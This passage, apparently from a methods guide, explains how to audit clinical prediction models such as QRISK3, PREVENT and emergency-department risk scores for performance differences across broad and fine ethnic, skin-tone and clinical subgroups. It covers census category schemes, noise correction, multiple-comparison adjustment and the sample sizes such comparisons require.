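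In September 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) separately proposed restricting the demographic questions in the census, describing race as an "immaterial" characteristic for the purpose of the count. The administration wants the 2030 census to stop asking about race and ethnicity, which every US census has recorded since 1790. The change was still only a proposal in November. That month, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) reported a warning that it would weaken the population figures used to calculate birth, death and disease rates. Hospitals could still ask their own patients about race and ethnicity, but they would find it harder to tell whether a group is rare in their data because few of its members live nearby or because few of them reach the hospital.

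A hospital that stores patients' detailed answers can regroup them if the standard categories change again. For example, it can count Lebanese patients as White to compare them with older data, or as Middle Eastern or North African under the 2024 standard. But it can't fully reconstruct the old categories for Hispanic patients. Before 2024, the standard had separate questions for Hispanic ethnicity and race, and a patient who answers only "Hispanic" to the new combined question gives no race.

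### The UK census groups

The 2021 census in England and Wales offered 19 ethnic groups under five headings: Asian, Black, Mixed, White and Other. The Asian groups were Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese and "any other Asian background", so a Korean patient in London shares a category with Filipino and Sri Lankan patients. The US standard lists Korean separately but names no Bangladeshi category. Each country names its own largest groups, so it is hard to compare a model's results across the two.

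The same word can also cover different people within one country. The 2001 census for England and Wales listed Chinese under "Chinese or other ethnic group", and the 2011 census moved it to the Asian heading. English hospitals continued to use the 2001 codes long afterwards. An auditor who combines hospital data with newer census figures needs to check whether "Asian" includes Chinese people in both.

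### QRISK3 and PREVENT

Developers of two widely used heart-risk models made opposite choices about these categories. QRISK3, which British doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, takes ethnicity as an input, with nine groups: White or not stated, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, other Asian, Black Caribbean, Black African, Chinese and other.

The finer groups can affect treatment. In QRISK3, the rate of heart attacks and strokes among otherwise similar men is about 1.7 times as high for Bangladeshi men as for White men, and about 0.66 times as high for Chinese men. If a White man's ten-year risk is 8%, the risk for a Bangladeshi man with the same measurements is about 13%, and for a Chinese man about 5%. British guidance advises doctors to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, at 10%. A single "Asian" category would give the Bangladeshi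 and Chinese men the same estimate.

QRISK3 also has an input for neighbourhood deprivation, so ethnicity adds information beyond deprivation. The remaining difference could reflect diet, poorly recorded smoking habits, or hardship that a neighbourhood average misses, so it isn't necessarily genetic.

The nine groups are still a compromise. Irish, Roma and Gypsy or Irish Traveller patients all count as White, as does anyone whose ethnicity is not recorded. Patients of mixed ethnicity have no category of their own. In 2024, the QRISK team published a successor, QR4, which keeps ethnicity as an input and adds others such as learning disability and chronic lung disease.

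The American Heart Association instead left race out of PREVENT, a set of equations that it released in 2023 and that the 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure uses. The older US equations had separate versions for Black and White patients, and doctors generally used the White version for everyone else. With PREVENT, doctors can optionally include an index of social deprivation for the patient's area, which measures some of the conditions that race had stood in for.

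The PREVENT equations estimate a patient's risk without using race, so clinics don't have to decide which category fits a Korean or mixed-race patient. But two patients with the same blood pressure, cholesterol and postcode get the same estimate even if their groups have different risks. If clinics stopped recording race and ethnicity because the equations don't use them, nobody could check whether the equations work equally well for Korean and Indian Americans.

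### Skin tone and the cost of bins

Skin tone varies continuously, so any set of skin-tone groups has arbitrary boundaries. The Fitzpatrick scale, the most common in dermatology, sorts people into six types by how easily they burn and tan. Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet treatment. The original four types described White patients, and dermatologists later added two more for brown and black skin, so the scale distinguishes light skin tones more finely than dark ones.

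The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022, has ten colour swatches that cover darker tones more evenly. Annotators match a person's skin to a swatch, but lighting and camera settings can affect the match. Dividing patients into ten groups also requires more patients. In 2025 draft guidance on pulse oximeters, the US Food and Drug Administration merged the ten tones into three bands: 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10.

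Using fewer bins makes each estimate more precise but hides part of the difference in performance. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls steadily from 90% for the lightest skin to 60% for the darkest, and an auditor has 300 patients with the disease, spread evenly across the range of skin tones. The table compares the lightest bin with the darkest.

| Number of bins | Patients per bin | Expected gap | Margin of error (95%) |
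|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 15 points | ±10 |
| 6 | 50 | 25 points | ±16 |
| 10 | 30 | 27 points | ±21 |

With two bins, the auditor reliably finds a gap but underestimates the 30-point drop by half. With ten, the estimate is nearly right on average but much less certain. The auditor could instead measure skin colour with an instrument, keep the exact values and fit a straight line to all 300 results, which would estimate the full 30-point drop with a margin of error of about 17 points. This works if accuracy falls roughly steadily as skin gets darker. If the model fails only on the very darkest skin, the line would understate the problem there, so the auditor should also check the results by bin.

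### How small groups disappear into "Other"

When a group is too small, researchers often merge it with others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, tested methods for distinguishing two types of lung cancer on tissue slides. They merged every race with fewer than 20 patients into "Others". This left 678 White patients, 98 "Others" and 165 patients whose race was not reported in one dataset, and 244 White patients, 123 Asian patients and 49 "Others" in another.

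"Others" contains 98 patients, which seems to be more than the rule allows. US datasets commonly record four races besides White, and four races with at most 19 patients each would total at most 76. "Others" therefore probably includes at least one race with 20 or more patients, which the rule should have kept separate.

The team's improved model reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups by 38% in the first dataset. But the groups compared were White patients, people of unknown race, and "Others", a mixture of other races. The improvement may have helped everyone in "Others", or it may have helped the largest race in it and harmed a smaller one. If "Others" consisted of 80 patients from one race, with 90% accuracy, and 18 from another, with 50%, the combined accuracy would be 83%, and the failure in the smaller group would be easy to miss. The figures are also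 imprecise because the researchers tested the model on 189 patients at a time, of whom only about 20 would be "Others". One extra error would change that group's accuracy by about five percentage points.

"Other" can also become large because the categories on a form don't fit the people who fill it in. In the 2020 US census, 43.5% of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million, either gave no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. Many of them did not identify with the racial categories offered. This was one of the main reasons OMB adopted a single question on race and ethnicity.

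When agencies must combine groups, OMB tells them to name each one instead of writing "other". With a label such as "Black, Asian and American Indian patients", readers at least know whose results they are seeing. An auditor should also publish the number of patients from each group, and keep the original labels so that someone with more data can separate the groups later.

Patients with no recorded race should be handled with similar care in the analysis. The 165 in the lung-cancer data make up 18% of the total and may differ from the rest, for example if they came from hospitals that didn't ask. Counting them as White, as QRISK3 does, could make the results for White patients less accurate and hide a problem among the people with the poorest hospital records.

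### Groups that patients and staff identify

Official schemes cover only some of the groups that a model might fail. To find others, Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools that Stanford's hospital system was considering, and asked who might be more likely to come to harm. The answers yielded eleven groups. Six concerned an illness or treatment, such as dialysis or chemotherapy, and two were socioeconomic (patients with limited English or low socioeconomic status). The other three were young Black athletes, patients with different lengths of hospital stay, and patients from outside Stanford.

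Many of these groups came with an explanation of how the tool might fail. For example, one tool predicts which repeat blood tests are unnecessary because the result will probably be stable. A clinician worried about its use in patients who restart blood thinners after a bleed. Their blood count may have been steady for days, but doctors still want to monitor it in case the bleeding returns.

Another tool looks for a rare heart-muscle disease in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). A developer explained that some patterns that suggest the disease in a person of northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. Comparing all Black patients with all White patients could miss this, because most Black patients are not young athletes.

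The third tool predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Patients who can't read their discharge instructions may take the wrong medicines and come back for a reason that has little to do with how ill they were. A model given only their medical records could not predict this.

These groups are hypotheses, since the team didn't measure whether the tools performed worse for them. A developer did say that earlier versions of the readmission tool had done worse for some of them (frail patients and those with diabetes or mental illness). The interviews all took place at one institution, and a rural clinic might produce a different list.

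Mahamadou and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a commercial AI system for breast screening performed similarly across race, ethnicity and age but worse for some groups defined by the appearance of the scan or the type of tumour. An audit limited to demographic groups would have missed this. They also cite work in which improving predictions for women with dense breast tissue reduced disparities for Black patients, so using a clinical category can sometimes help developers reduce a racial disparity.

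### Criteria for choosing a category

An audit should include a category if someone can explain how the trait might affect the model. The trait might change the input, as skin tone changes an oximeter reading, or the recorded outcome, as unequal spending changed the costs in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. The explanation doesn't have to be biological, and it doesn't need to be proven in advance because the audit will test it.

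Staff also have to record the trait reliably. Wrong labels usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 60% for Korean patients and 80% for everyone else, but 30% of the patients recorded as Korean are not Korean. The measured sensitivity for Korean patients would be 66%, and the gap would look almost a third smaller than it is. OMB recommends asking people directly wherever possible. When staff classify people by sight, OMB advises against going beyond the seven minimum categories, since few observers can tell a Korean patient from a Japanese one.

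Asking patients works only if they recognise themselves in the categories. When the Census Bureau tested a Middle Eastern or North African option, only 12.6% of Armenian respondents chose it and 79% still chose White. None of the Somali respondents chose it, although Somalia is in the Arab League, and 94% described themselves as Black. Small changes in wording also matter. In tests, fewer people reported more than one group when they saw a note telling them that they could, so OMB dropped the note.

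The category should also be relevant to a decision. If a readmission model performs poorly for patients with limited English, the hospital can provide interpreters and translated instructions. If no result would change the model or anyone's care, recording the trait takes up patients' time and adds privacy risk for little benefit. Tan and Benos warn that sensitive details make it easier to identify people when someone links datasets, and a rare ethnicity in a small town can be enough to single out a patient.

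Few categories meet all these criteria. For example, there is a clear reason why an unhoused patient might return to hospital, and the hospital could act on it, but routine records seldom describe housing reliably. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend adding standard fields for housing stability, interpreter use, preferred language for discharge instructions and detailed insurance type. They suggest starting with the few fields that matter most for a particular tool, because collecting everything would be costly and intrusive.

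For traits that belong in the record, it is safer to ask for more detail than the first audit will use. An analyst can easily merge Korean and Japanese patients into "Asian", but if the form offered only "Asian", the hospital would have to contact every Asian patient again to separate them.

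## Test whether a broad category hides real differences

Once a hospital has recorded fine categories as well as broad ones, an auditor can check whether a model's result for "Asian" patients also holds for Korean or Indian patients. Movva and colleagues did this with the 418,000 emergency visits described earlier. Their procedure is a good one to follow, with a few changes. The auditor measures performance in every fine group, checks whether the differences exceed sampling error, and then looks for the cause.

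### The Boston comparison

The data came from visits by 201,000 adults to one Boston hospital. Patients reported their own race at registration and could choose a broad label such as "Asian" or a finer one such as "Asian – Chinese". The team sorted patients into four broad categories (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and 26 fine groups. Patients who gave only the broad label formed their own fine group within each category.

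The team tested five risk scores. Two, NEWS and CART, are simple scores that doctors already use, based on vital signs and age. The other three were logistic regressions, which calculate risk from a weighted sum of a patient's features, in this case 64 of them, including age, blood pressure, existing illnesses and the triage nurse's urgency rating. Each regression predicted a different outcome: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death or rapid transfer to intensive care (6%), or a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%).

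The team trained the models on 30% of the patients and tested them on the other 70%, whereas the usual practice is to train on most of the data. More training data barely changed the models' predictions, and a larger test set made the results for small groups more precise.

They then compared each fine group with its broad category on four measures: AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Four categories, three outcomes and four measures gave 48 combinations. In 34 of these combinations, at least one fine group differed significantly from its category for the trained models. The false positive rate, which measures how often the model raises false alarms, differed in all 12 combinations of category and outcome, while AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, differed in only six.

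For all three outcomes, the models had a lower area under the precision-recall curve for Brazilian patients, whom the team counted as White, than for White patients overall. The admission model also missed a larger share of the Brazilian patients who needed a bed. Korean and Southeast Asian patients were often outliers among Asian patients. The admission model did worse for Mexican, Colombian and South American patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients.

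### Variation within and between categories

Significance tests show that some fine groups differ, but not whether those differences are large compared with the gaps most audits report between broad categories. To find out, Movva and colleagues compared two standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average.

Between-category variation was the standard deviation of the four broad categories' results. If their false negative rates were 20%, 22%, 24% and 26%, it would be 2.6 percentage points. Within-category variation was the average of four standard deviations, each calculated across the fine groups in one category. If five Asian groups had rates of 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 35%, the Asian category's standard deviation would be 7.9 points.

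Variation within the four broad categories was larger than variation between them for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, and in some cases more than twice as large. An audit of only the broad categories would have missed much of the variation between the smaller groups within them.

The nine-out-of-twelve result is less decisive than it looks. The 12 pairs share the same patients and models, so they aren't independent, and a standard deviation based on four categories is imprecise. The calculation also gives every fine group equal weight, so the 586 Portuguese patients count as much as the 117,403 White patients who gave no further detail. The result therefore describes how much groups differ, but is less informative about how many patients the broad figure misleads.

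### Why small groups seem to vary more

Fine groups are smaller than broad ones, so their results would vary more even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, worked out the size of this effect. For *K* groups, where σₖ is the standard error of group *k*'s result,

expected observed variance = true variance + (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/*K*

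The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the last term is the average sampling variance, which is noise. About 540 of the 774 visits by Korean patients would be in the test set, and at the average event rate, about 33 of those would end in death or intensive care. If the model's true sensitivity were 80%, the standard error of its measured sensitivity would be seven percentage points for Korean patients and 0.4 points for all White patients. The measured sensitivities of five groups the size of the Korean one would therefore have a standard deviation of about seven points even if the model were equally sensitive for all of them.

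Movva and colleagues made three checks against this kind of noise.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets 1,000 times, refitted the models each time and used the spread of results to calculate confidence intervals. But all the test sets came from the same visits, and any two shared about 70% of their patients, so the results varied less than they would with new patients. For a simple rate such as sensitivity, the standard formula for sampling without replacement implies that these intervals are only about two-thirds as wide as they should be.

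**Bonferroni correction.** The team made 312 comparisons (26 groups, three outcomes and four measures), so about 16 would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so here the original p-value had to be below 0.00016. This is strict enough to offset much of the problem with the narrow intervals. After allowing for them, a result that only just passed would still have a p-value of about 0.01, and chance would produce about four such results in 312 tests. But 27 of the 34 combinations also passed a stricter threshold, at which chance would produce fewer than one.

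The NEWS results are further evidence that the differences are real. NEWS needed no training, so the team could use a standard bootstrap, which draws new datasets of the original size with replacement and avoids the overlap problem. At least one fine group differed significantly in 22 of the 48 combinations, but only two of those 22 involved AUROC.

The Bonferroni correction applies to individual groups, not to the comparison of within-category and between-category variation. To check that comparison, the team cut each broad category to about 15% of its size, so that the average broad category was as large as the average fine group. Within-category variation was still larger for the same nine pairs.

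This check removes only part of the noise. The fine groups average about 15,000 visits only because two of them are huge. The other 24 are all below average, and the median is about 1,900. Going by the published visit counts, the fine groups' average sampling variance was still about three times that of the shrunken categories. The individual differences are well supported, but the claim that variation within categories is usually larger is therefore less secure.

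An auditor can make the comparison better in two ways. The first is to repeatedly shuffle the fine labels at random among the patients in a broad category, keeping the group sizes the same and recalculating the standard deviation each time. If the real groups vary more than the groups in almost all the shuffles, noise alone is an unlikely explanation. The second is to subtract the average sampling variance from the observed variance, setting any negative result to zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives this formula and warns that uncorrected figures can't be compared fairly between different groupings, because each grouping adds a different amount of noise.

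Correcting for noise can reverse a conclusion. In a test on a public income dataset, Lum and colleagues found significant differences between groups using the usual measures, but these disappeared after the correction. They also found that bootstrapping adds a second round of sampling error, which needs its own correction.

The choice of measure matters too. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against using the area under the precision-recall curve to compare groups with different outcome rates. They also advise against expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, because it is larger in smaller samples even when the model is equally well calibrated.

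Movva and colleagues used both measures and found that calibration error differed significantly within categories in 8 of 12 cases, but some of that is probably due to group size. With about 540 test visits and ten risk bands, even a perfectly calibrated admission model would appear to be off by around four percentage points, compared with an error of 2.5 points for the whole dataset. Neither resampling nor the Bonferroni correction removes this bias, because it shifts the estimate in the same direction every time.

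### Finding the cause of a gap

If a difference survives these checks, the next step is to find out why it exists. Movva and colleagues examined four possible causes.

Small groups provide fewer training examples, but group size had no significant correlation with any of the four performance measures for admission or for death or intensive care. For return visits, it correlated significantly with two of the four. Size therefore doesn't explain most of the gaps, although a test of 26 groups could miss a moderate correlation. The result also may not apply to image models, which have many more parameters to learn than a logistic regression with 64 features.

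Developers can check whether unequal group sizes cause a performance gap by shrinking the larger group and retraining the model. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* describes such a test, which reduced the number of White patients. This did not fully remove the gap between White patients (AUROC 0.726) and Hispanic patients (0.713), but that gap was small enough to be due to chance, so the test is weak evidence about its cause.

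In the Boston data, the groups with unusual model performance were often those with unusual outcome rates, including Brazilian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients. Across the 26 groups, the outcome rate was correlated with every performance measure except AUROC, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.88. For example, the hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than White patients overall, and the model produced more false negatives and fewer false positives for them. But AUROC also varied within some categories and was not correlated with the outcome rate, so differences in performance must have other causes too.

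The team compared how common each diagnosis was in a narrow group and in the rest of its broad category. Hypothyroidism was 2.9 times as common in Indian patients as in other Asian patients, and a diagnosis of alcohol abuse was 3.5 times as common in Korean patients. One form of hypertensive heart disease was nine times as common in Russian patients as in other White patients. Black patients who named a specific origin, such as Cape Verdean or Caribbean, had fewer illnesses than those who didn't, perhaps because more of them were immigrants, who tend to be healthier than people born in the United States.

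The same symptom may carry a different risk in different groups. To test this, the team fitted two regressions within each broad category. The first gave each fine group its own baseline risk but gave each feature the same weight in every group. The second also let the weights differ between groups, and it fitted significantly better for admission and for death or intensive care in all four categories.

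The triage nurse's urgency rating was one of the features whose weight varied. In three of the four categories, a given rating didn't mean the same for each group, as it would if nurses rated everyone consistently by their risk of getting worse. A model that relies on the rating would carry over any inconsistency in the nurses' judgements.

This last test assumes independent observations, but many patients made several visits. It also tends to exaggerate differences when a group has fewer events than the model has features. At the average rate, Korean patients would have had about 46 deaths or intensive-care transfers, fewer than the model's 64 features. It is more reliable to check whether separate weights improve predictions for new patients.

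### When unequal performance is expected

A performance gap between groups doesn't always mean that a better model is possible. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even models that make the best possible prediction from the available information generally perform differently across groups when the groups' patients differ.

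Suppose a model assigns each patient a risk of either 50% or 10%, and both figures are exactly right in each of two patient groups. The hospital flags everyone with a 50% risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 50% risk (flagged) | 500 | 200 |
| Patients at 10% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 800 |
| Patients who have the outcome | 300 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 12% |
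| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The model misses a much larger share of the outcomes in group B, although its risk estimates are equally accurate for both groups. Group B has so many low-risk patients that they account for a larger share of its outcomes. Brazilian patients in Boston had the same pattern of fewer admissions, more false negatives and fewer false positives. Movva and colleagues attributed this to the model underestimating these patients' risk, but a well-calibrated model could also produce it. An auditor can check whether the model underestimated risk by comparing predicted with observed admissions among Brazilian patients.

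Whether a gap is expected depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe four basic cases for a model that doesn't use group membership as an input.

| What differs between the groups | Example | Comparison that should remove the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patient features only | One group arrives with milder symptoms, but each symptom carries the same risk | Patients with the same features |
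| How common the disease is | A tumour looks the same in both groups but is rarer in one | Sick patients with sick patients, and healthy with healthy |
| The risk that goes with given features | The same blood pressure leads to more strokes in one group | Neither of the above |
| How the disease appears | The same disease causes different symptoms in one group | Neither of the above |

In the last two cases, a model would be more accurate if it took the patient's group into account. Even with the best possible predictions for each group, sensitivity might differ between groups, but patients with the same predicted risk would have the same outcome rate in every group.

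To find out which case applies, Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary one. The auditor gives more weight to patients in the whole test population who resemble the group, then compares the model's weighted performance with its actual performance in the group. In the example above, reweighting group A so that 20% of its patients are at high risk lowers its sensitivity to 56%, the same as group B's, so the mix of patients explains the whole gap. If group B's sensitivity had been 45%, 11 percentage points would remain unexplained.

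The team tried this on US census survey data. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in their recorded features explained much of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those differences generally didn't explain much of the gap, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

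A gap that disappears in a controlled evaluation may still be a problem. A poor model that ignores group membership can pass the evaluation, because it is equally bad for similar patients in both groups. The evaluation also assumes that the records are accurate. If nurses underrate the urgency of Korean patients' symptoms, those patients will look like a lower-risk group, and the resulting errors will look expected. A hospital that misses 44% of the outcomes in group B still has to decide whether that is acceptable, even if the current data allow no better prediction. It could lower the threshold for flagging patients or add a new medical test.

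A chest X-ray model can rank patients about equally well in every group but still have different error rates when the same cut-off is used for all of them. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding and tested it on 1,757 images from five racial groups. AUROC, which measures ranking, did not differ significantly between the groups, but the rate at which the model wrongly called people with a finding healthy did. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the same pattern in two large X-ray collections. An auditor would have missed the difference by checking only AUROC, and might have concluded from error rates alone that the model couldn't read some groups' X-rays as well.

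### Evidence from other hospitals

The Boston results come from one emergency department, and the fine labels cover some categories much better than others. In 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients, the record had only the broad label. Brazilian patients who chose only "White" are therefore in the comparison group, which probably makes the Brazilian gap look smaller than it is. The team also followed census guidelines in counting Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White, a classification some researchers dispute.

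Two larger studies have since tested PREVENT, the heart-risk equations that leave out race, in Asian patients. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 361,778 patients in Northern California, 81,424 of them Asian. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 542,848 adults in Southern California, 110,855 of them Asian.

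Both reported the C statistic, a version of AUROC for events that happen over time. The published figures are detailed enough to subtract the expected noise and compare variation within the Asian category with variation between broad categories.

| Standard deviation of the C statistic | Northern California | Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories, as observed | 0.025 | 0.008 |
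| Between broad categories, noise removed | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Within the Asian category, as observed | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Within the Asian category, noise removed | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The variation among Asian groups was about the same in the north and the south, and roughly half of the observed variance was noise. This variation was smaller than the variation between broad categories in the north, but larger in the south. The northern comparison included Hispanic patients and Black patients, whom the equations ranked least well. The southern one included only White, Asian and Pacific Islander adults, whose results were similar. Whether variation within a category is larger than variation between categories therefore depends partly on which broad categories are compared.

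The equations also performed worst for different groups in the two studies. In Southern California, the C statistic was highest for Chinese adults (0.81) and lowest for Vietnamese adults (0.74). In Northern California, it was highest for Asian Indian patients (0.85) and lowest for Filipino and Japanese patients (0.79), and it was 0.83 for both Vietnamese and Chinese patients. Most of the intervals overlap, so chance may explain some of these differences. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a model will perform poorly for the same groups at its own site as it did elsewhere.

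Calibration gave clearer results. In Southern California, the basic equation predicted 18% too many heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure among Asian adults overall. The excess was 39% for Korean adults (95% confidence interval 24% to 56%) but only 6% for Filipino adults (2% to 11%). In both studies, the equations overestimated risk for Chinese patients, by 29% in the south and 54% in the north. At those rates, a Chinese patient with a predicted risk of 8% would have a true risk of about 5% or 6%.

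A fuller version of the equation adds kidney and blood-sugar results and neighbourhood deprivation. In Southern California, it brought the average prediction for Asian patients close to the correct level by lowering predictions across all groups, but it did little to reduce the differences between Asian groups. With the basic equation, the ratio of predicted to observed events was 1.34 times as high in the highest Asian group as in the lowest. With the fuller equation, it was 1.29 times as high.

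Yan and colleagues found little variation among Hispanic patients, with C statistics from 0.80 to 0.82, which seems to conflict with the Boston results. But they used only three Hispanic groups, and half of these patients were in "other Hispanic", so they could not have detected a difference between Salvadoran and Colombian patients, for example. Missing data affected both studies. Among patients of eligible age without earlier heart disease, Yan and colleagues excluded 45% because their records lacked a key measurement. In the study by Au and colleagues, 24% of the Asian adults had not specified an ethnicity.

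There is less evidence from outside the United States. The review *AI-driven cardiovascular risk prediction in patients with diabetes* describes two multi-ethnic groups in Singapore for whom existing heart-risk models were useful only after researchers adjusted them to local event rates. Even then, calibration could differ between subgroups.

In medical imaging, the finer groups are usually too small for a comparison like the one in Boston. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) tested a system that ranks chest X-rays by urgency and reported that it agreed best with the reference ratings for Asian patients, but there were only 68 of them. If the mix of Asian patients were the same as in Boston, about three would be Korean.

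The largest differences in imaging may also lie outside ethnic categories. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to sort chest X-rays into 15 groups and measured how well a model detected an enlarged heart in each. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, varying much more than it did between groups based on recorded traits. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the model labelled nearly everyone as having an enlarged heart, including 98% of the patients who did not. Differences in how common the condition was could not explain the whole range. Splitting "Asian" into finer categories might not have revealed these disparities.

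## Calculate how many patients each group needs

Before running the model, an auditor can estimate how precise a group's result will be from the number of patients in the group, the share who have the event and a reasonable guess at the model's performance. This estimate often shows that a planned comparison can't answer the auditor's question.

### The precision of a group's result

Sensitivity describes only the patients who have the event, so its precision depends on how many of them there are. For a group with *m* events and a model with sensitivity *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

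1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)

In the Boston emergency data, Asian patients made 18,321 visits. At the average event rate of 6%, about 1,099 of those visits would end in death or a transfer to intensive care. If the model's sensitivity is 70%, its margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/1,099), or about 3 percentage points. Korean patients made 774 visits, which at the same rate gives about 46 events and a margin of 13 points.

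The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so halving it requires four times as many events. A margin of 5 points for Korean patients would require 323 events, or about 5,400 visits, seven times as many as they made.

Other measures have their own formulas. The last two rows of this table use the ones recommended in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024).

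| Assumed true performance | Asian patients (18,321 visits) | Korean patients (774 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 70% | ±2.7 points | ±13 points |
| False positive rate of 10% | ±0.4 points | ±2.2 points |
| AUROC of 0.80 | ±0.013 | ±0.066 |
| Observed events equal to predicted events (ratio of 1) | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.76 to 1.32 |

The false positive rate is much more precise than sensitivity because it is calculated from the 94% of visits that end without an event. This may partly explain why Movva and colleagues found significant differences in false positive rates more often than in AUROC, since a difference is easier to detect in a measure with less sampling error.

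The margins in the table are too narrow for two reasons. First, they are calculated as if every visit were available for testing. The Boston team tested on 70% of patients, and doing the same would widen the Korean margin for sensitivity to about 16 points. Second, they are calculated as if each visit came from a different patient, but the 201,000 patients averaged about two visits each. A model that misses a patient's first crisis may well miss the next one for the same reason, so a second visit adds less information than a new patient would.

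Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of events per patient and ρ measures how similar each patient's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If every patient with an event had two and ρ were 0.5, both margins for sensitivity would widen by 22%, to about 3.3 points for Asian patients and 16 for Korean patients. The true effect in Boston is probably smaller, because a patient can die only once and many patients would have only one event. An auditor can avoid the problem by using one visit per patient, or allow for it by resampling whole patients instead of visits when calculating intervals.

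The simple formula also fails when there are very few events. If a model flags five out of five deaths, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the sensitivity were certainly 100%. The Wilson method, which works better for small counts, gives an interval of 57% to 100%. With 46 events, the two methods nearly agree.

### The number needed to detect a gap

Comparing two groups takes more data than describing one. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another, and the auditor has the same number of events, *m*, in each. The standard error of the measured gap is

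√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/*m*) = √(0.37/*m*)

At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor reports a difference if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, sampling error would push the measured gap below the cutoff about half the time. To have 80% power, the true gap must exceed the cutoff by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.80 in total. Setting 0.10 equal to 2.80 × √(0.37/*m*) gives

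*m* = 0.37 × (2.80/0.10)² ≈ 290 events per group

At a 6% event rate, that means about 4,800 visits per group.

If the auditor makes 26 comparisons and applies a Bonferroni correction, each p-value must fall below 0.05/26, or about 0.0019. The cutoff rises from 1.96 to 3.10 standard errors. With the 0.84 added for 80% power, the total rises from 2.80 to 3.94. The number of events needed grows with the square of this total, so it roughly doubles.

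| True sensitivities | Events per group, one comparison | Visits at a 6% rate | Events per group, 26 comparisons | Visits at a 6% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 78 | 1,300 | 155 | 2,600 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 4,800 | 575 | 9,600 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 18,200 | 2,160 | 36,000 |

The size of the gap affects the number of events needed far more than the correction does. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 takes nearly four times as many events, so an auditor should decide early how large a gap would be worth acting on.

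A small group needs fewer events if the comparison group is very large. The larger group then adds almost no sampling error, so only the small group's 0.7 × 0.3 term remains. The small group therefore needs about 165 events, or 2,700 visits. But the median fine group in Boston made only about 1,900 visits, so at least half of the 26 groups would still have too few.

With 46 events, an audit would have about a 32% chance of detecting that sensitivity was 70% for Korean patients and 80% for everyone else. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. Any statistically significant difference it found would probably exaggerate the true 10-point gap, since the measured gap would have to be at least 13 points to be significant.

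The event rate can matter more than the size of the dataset. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026), a review of commercial AI products for radiology, examined 21 datasets that researchers had used to test tuberculosis detectors. It checked whether each dataset could reveal a sex difference if a detector found 95% of cases in one sex and 85% in the other. This takes about 140 men and 140 women with tuberculosis, according to a slightly more exact version of the formula above.

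By that standard, 14 of the 21 datasets were probably too small. One had 5,887 people, but only about 16 of them (0.3%) had tuberculosis. At that rate, the researchers would have needed more than 51,000 people of each sex. In another dataset, half the people had tuberculosis, so 280 of each sex would have been enough. Sex usually divides patients into two large groups, so these datasets would be even less able to compare ethnic groups.

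### Testing many groups

If a model works equally well for all 26 groups, an auditor who tests each group at the 5% level still has about a 74% chance (1 − 0.95²⁶) of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance below 5%, but it makes real problems harder to find. With the correction, the auditor could reliably detect a problem for Korean patients only if the model's sensitivity were about 29 percentage points lower for them than for everyone else.

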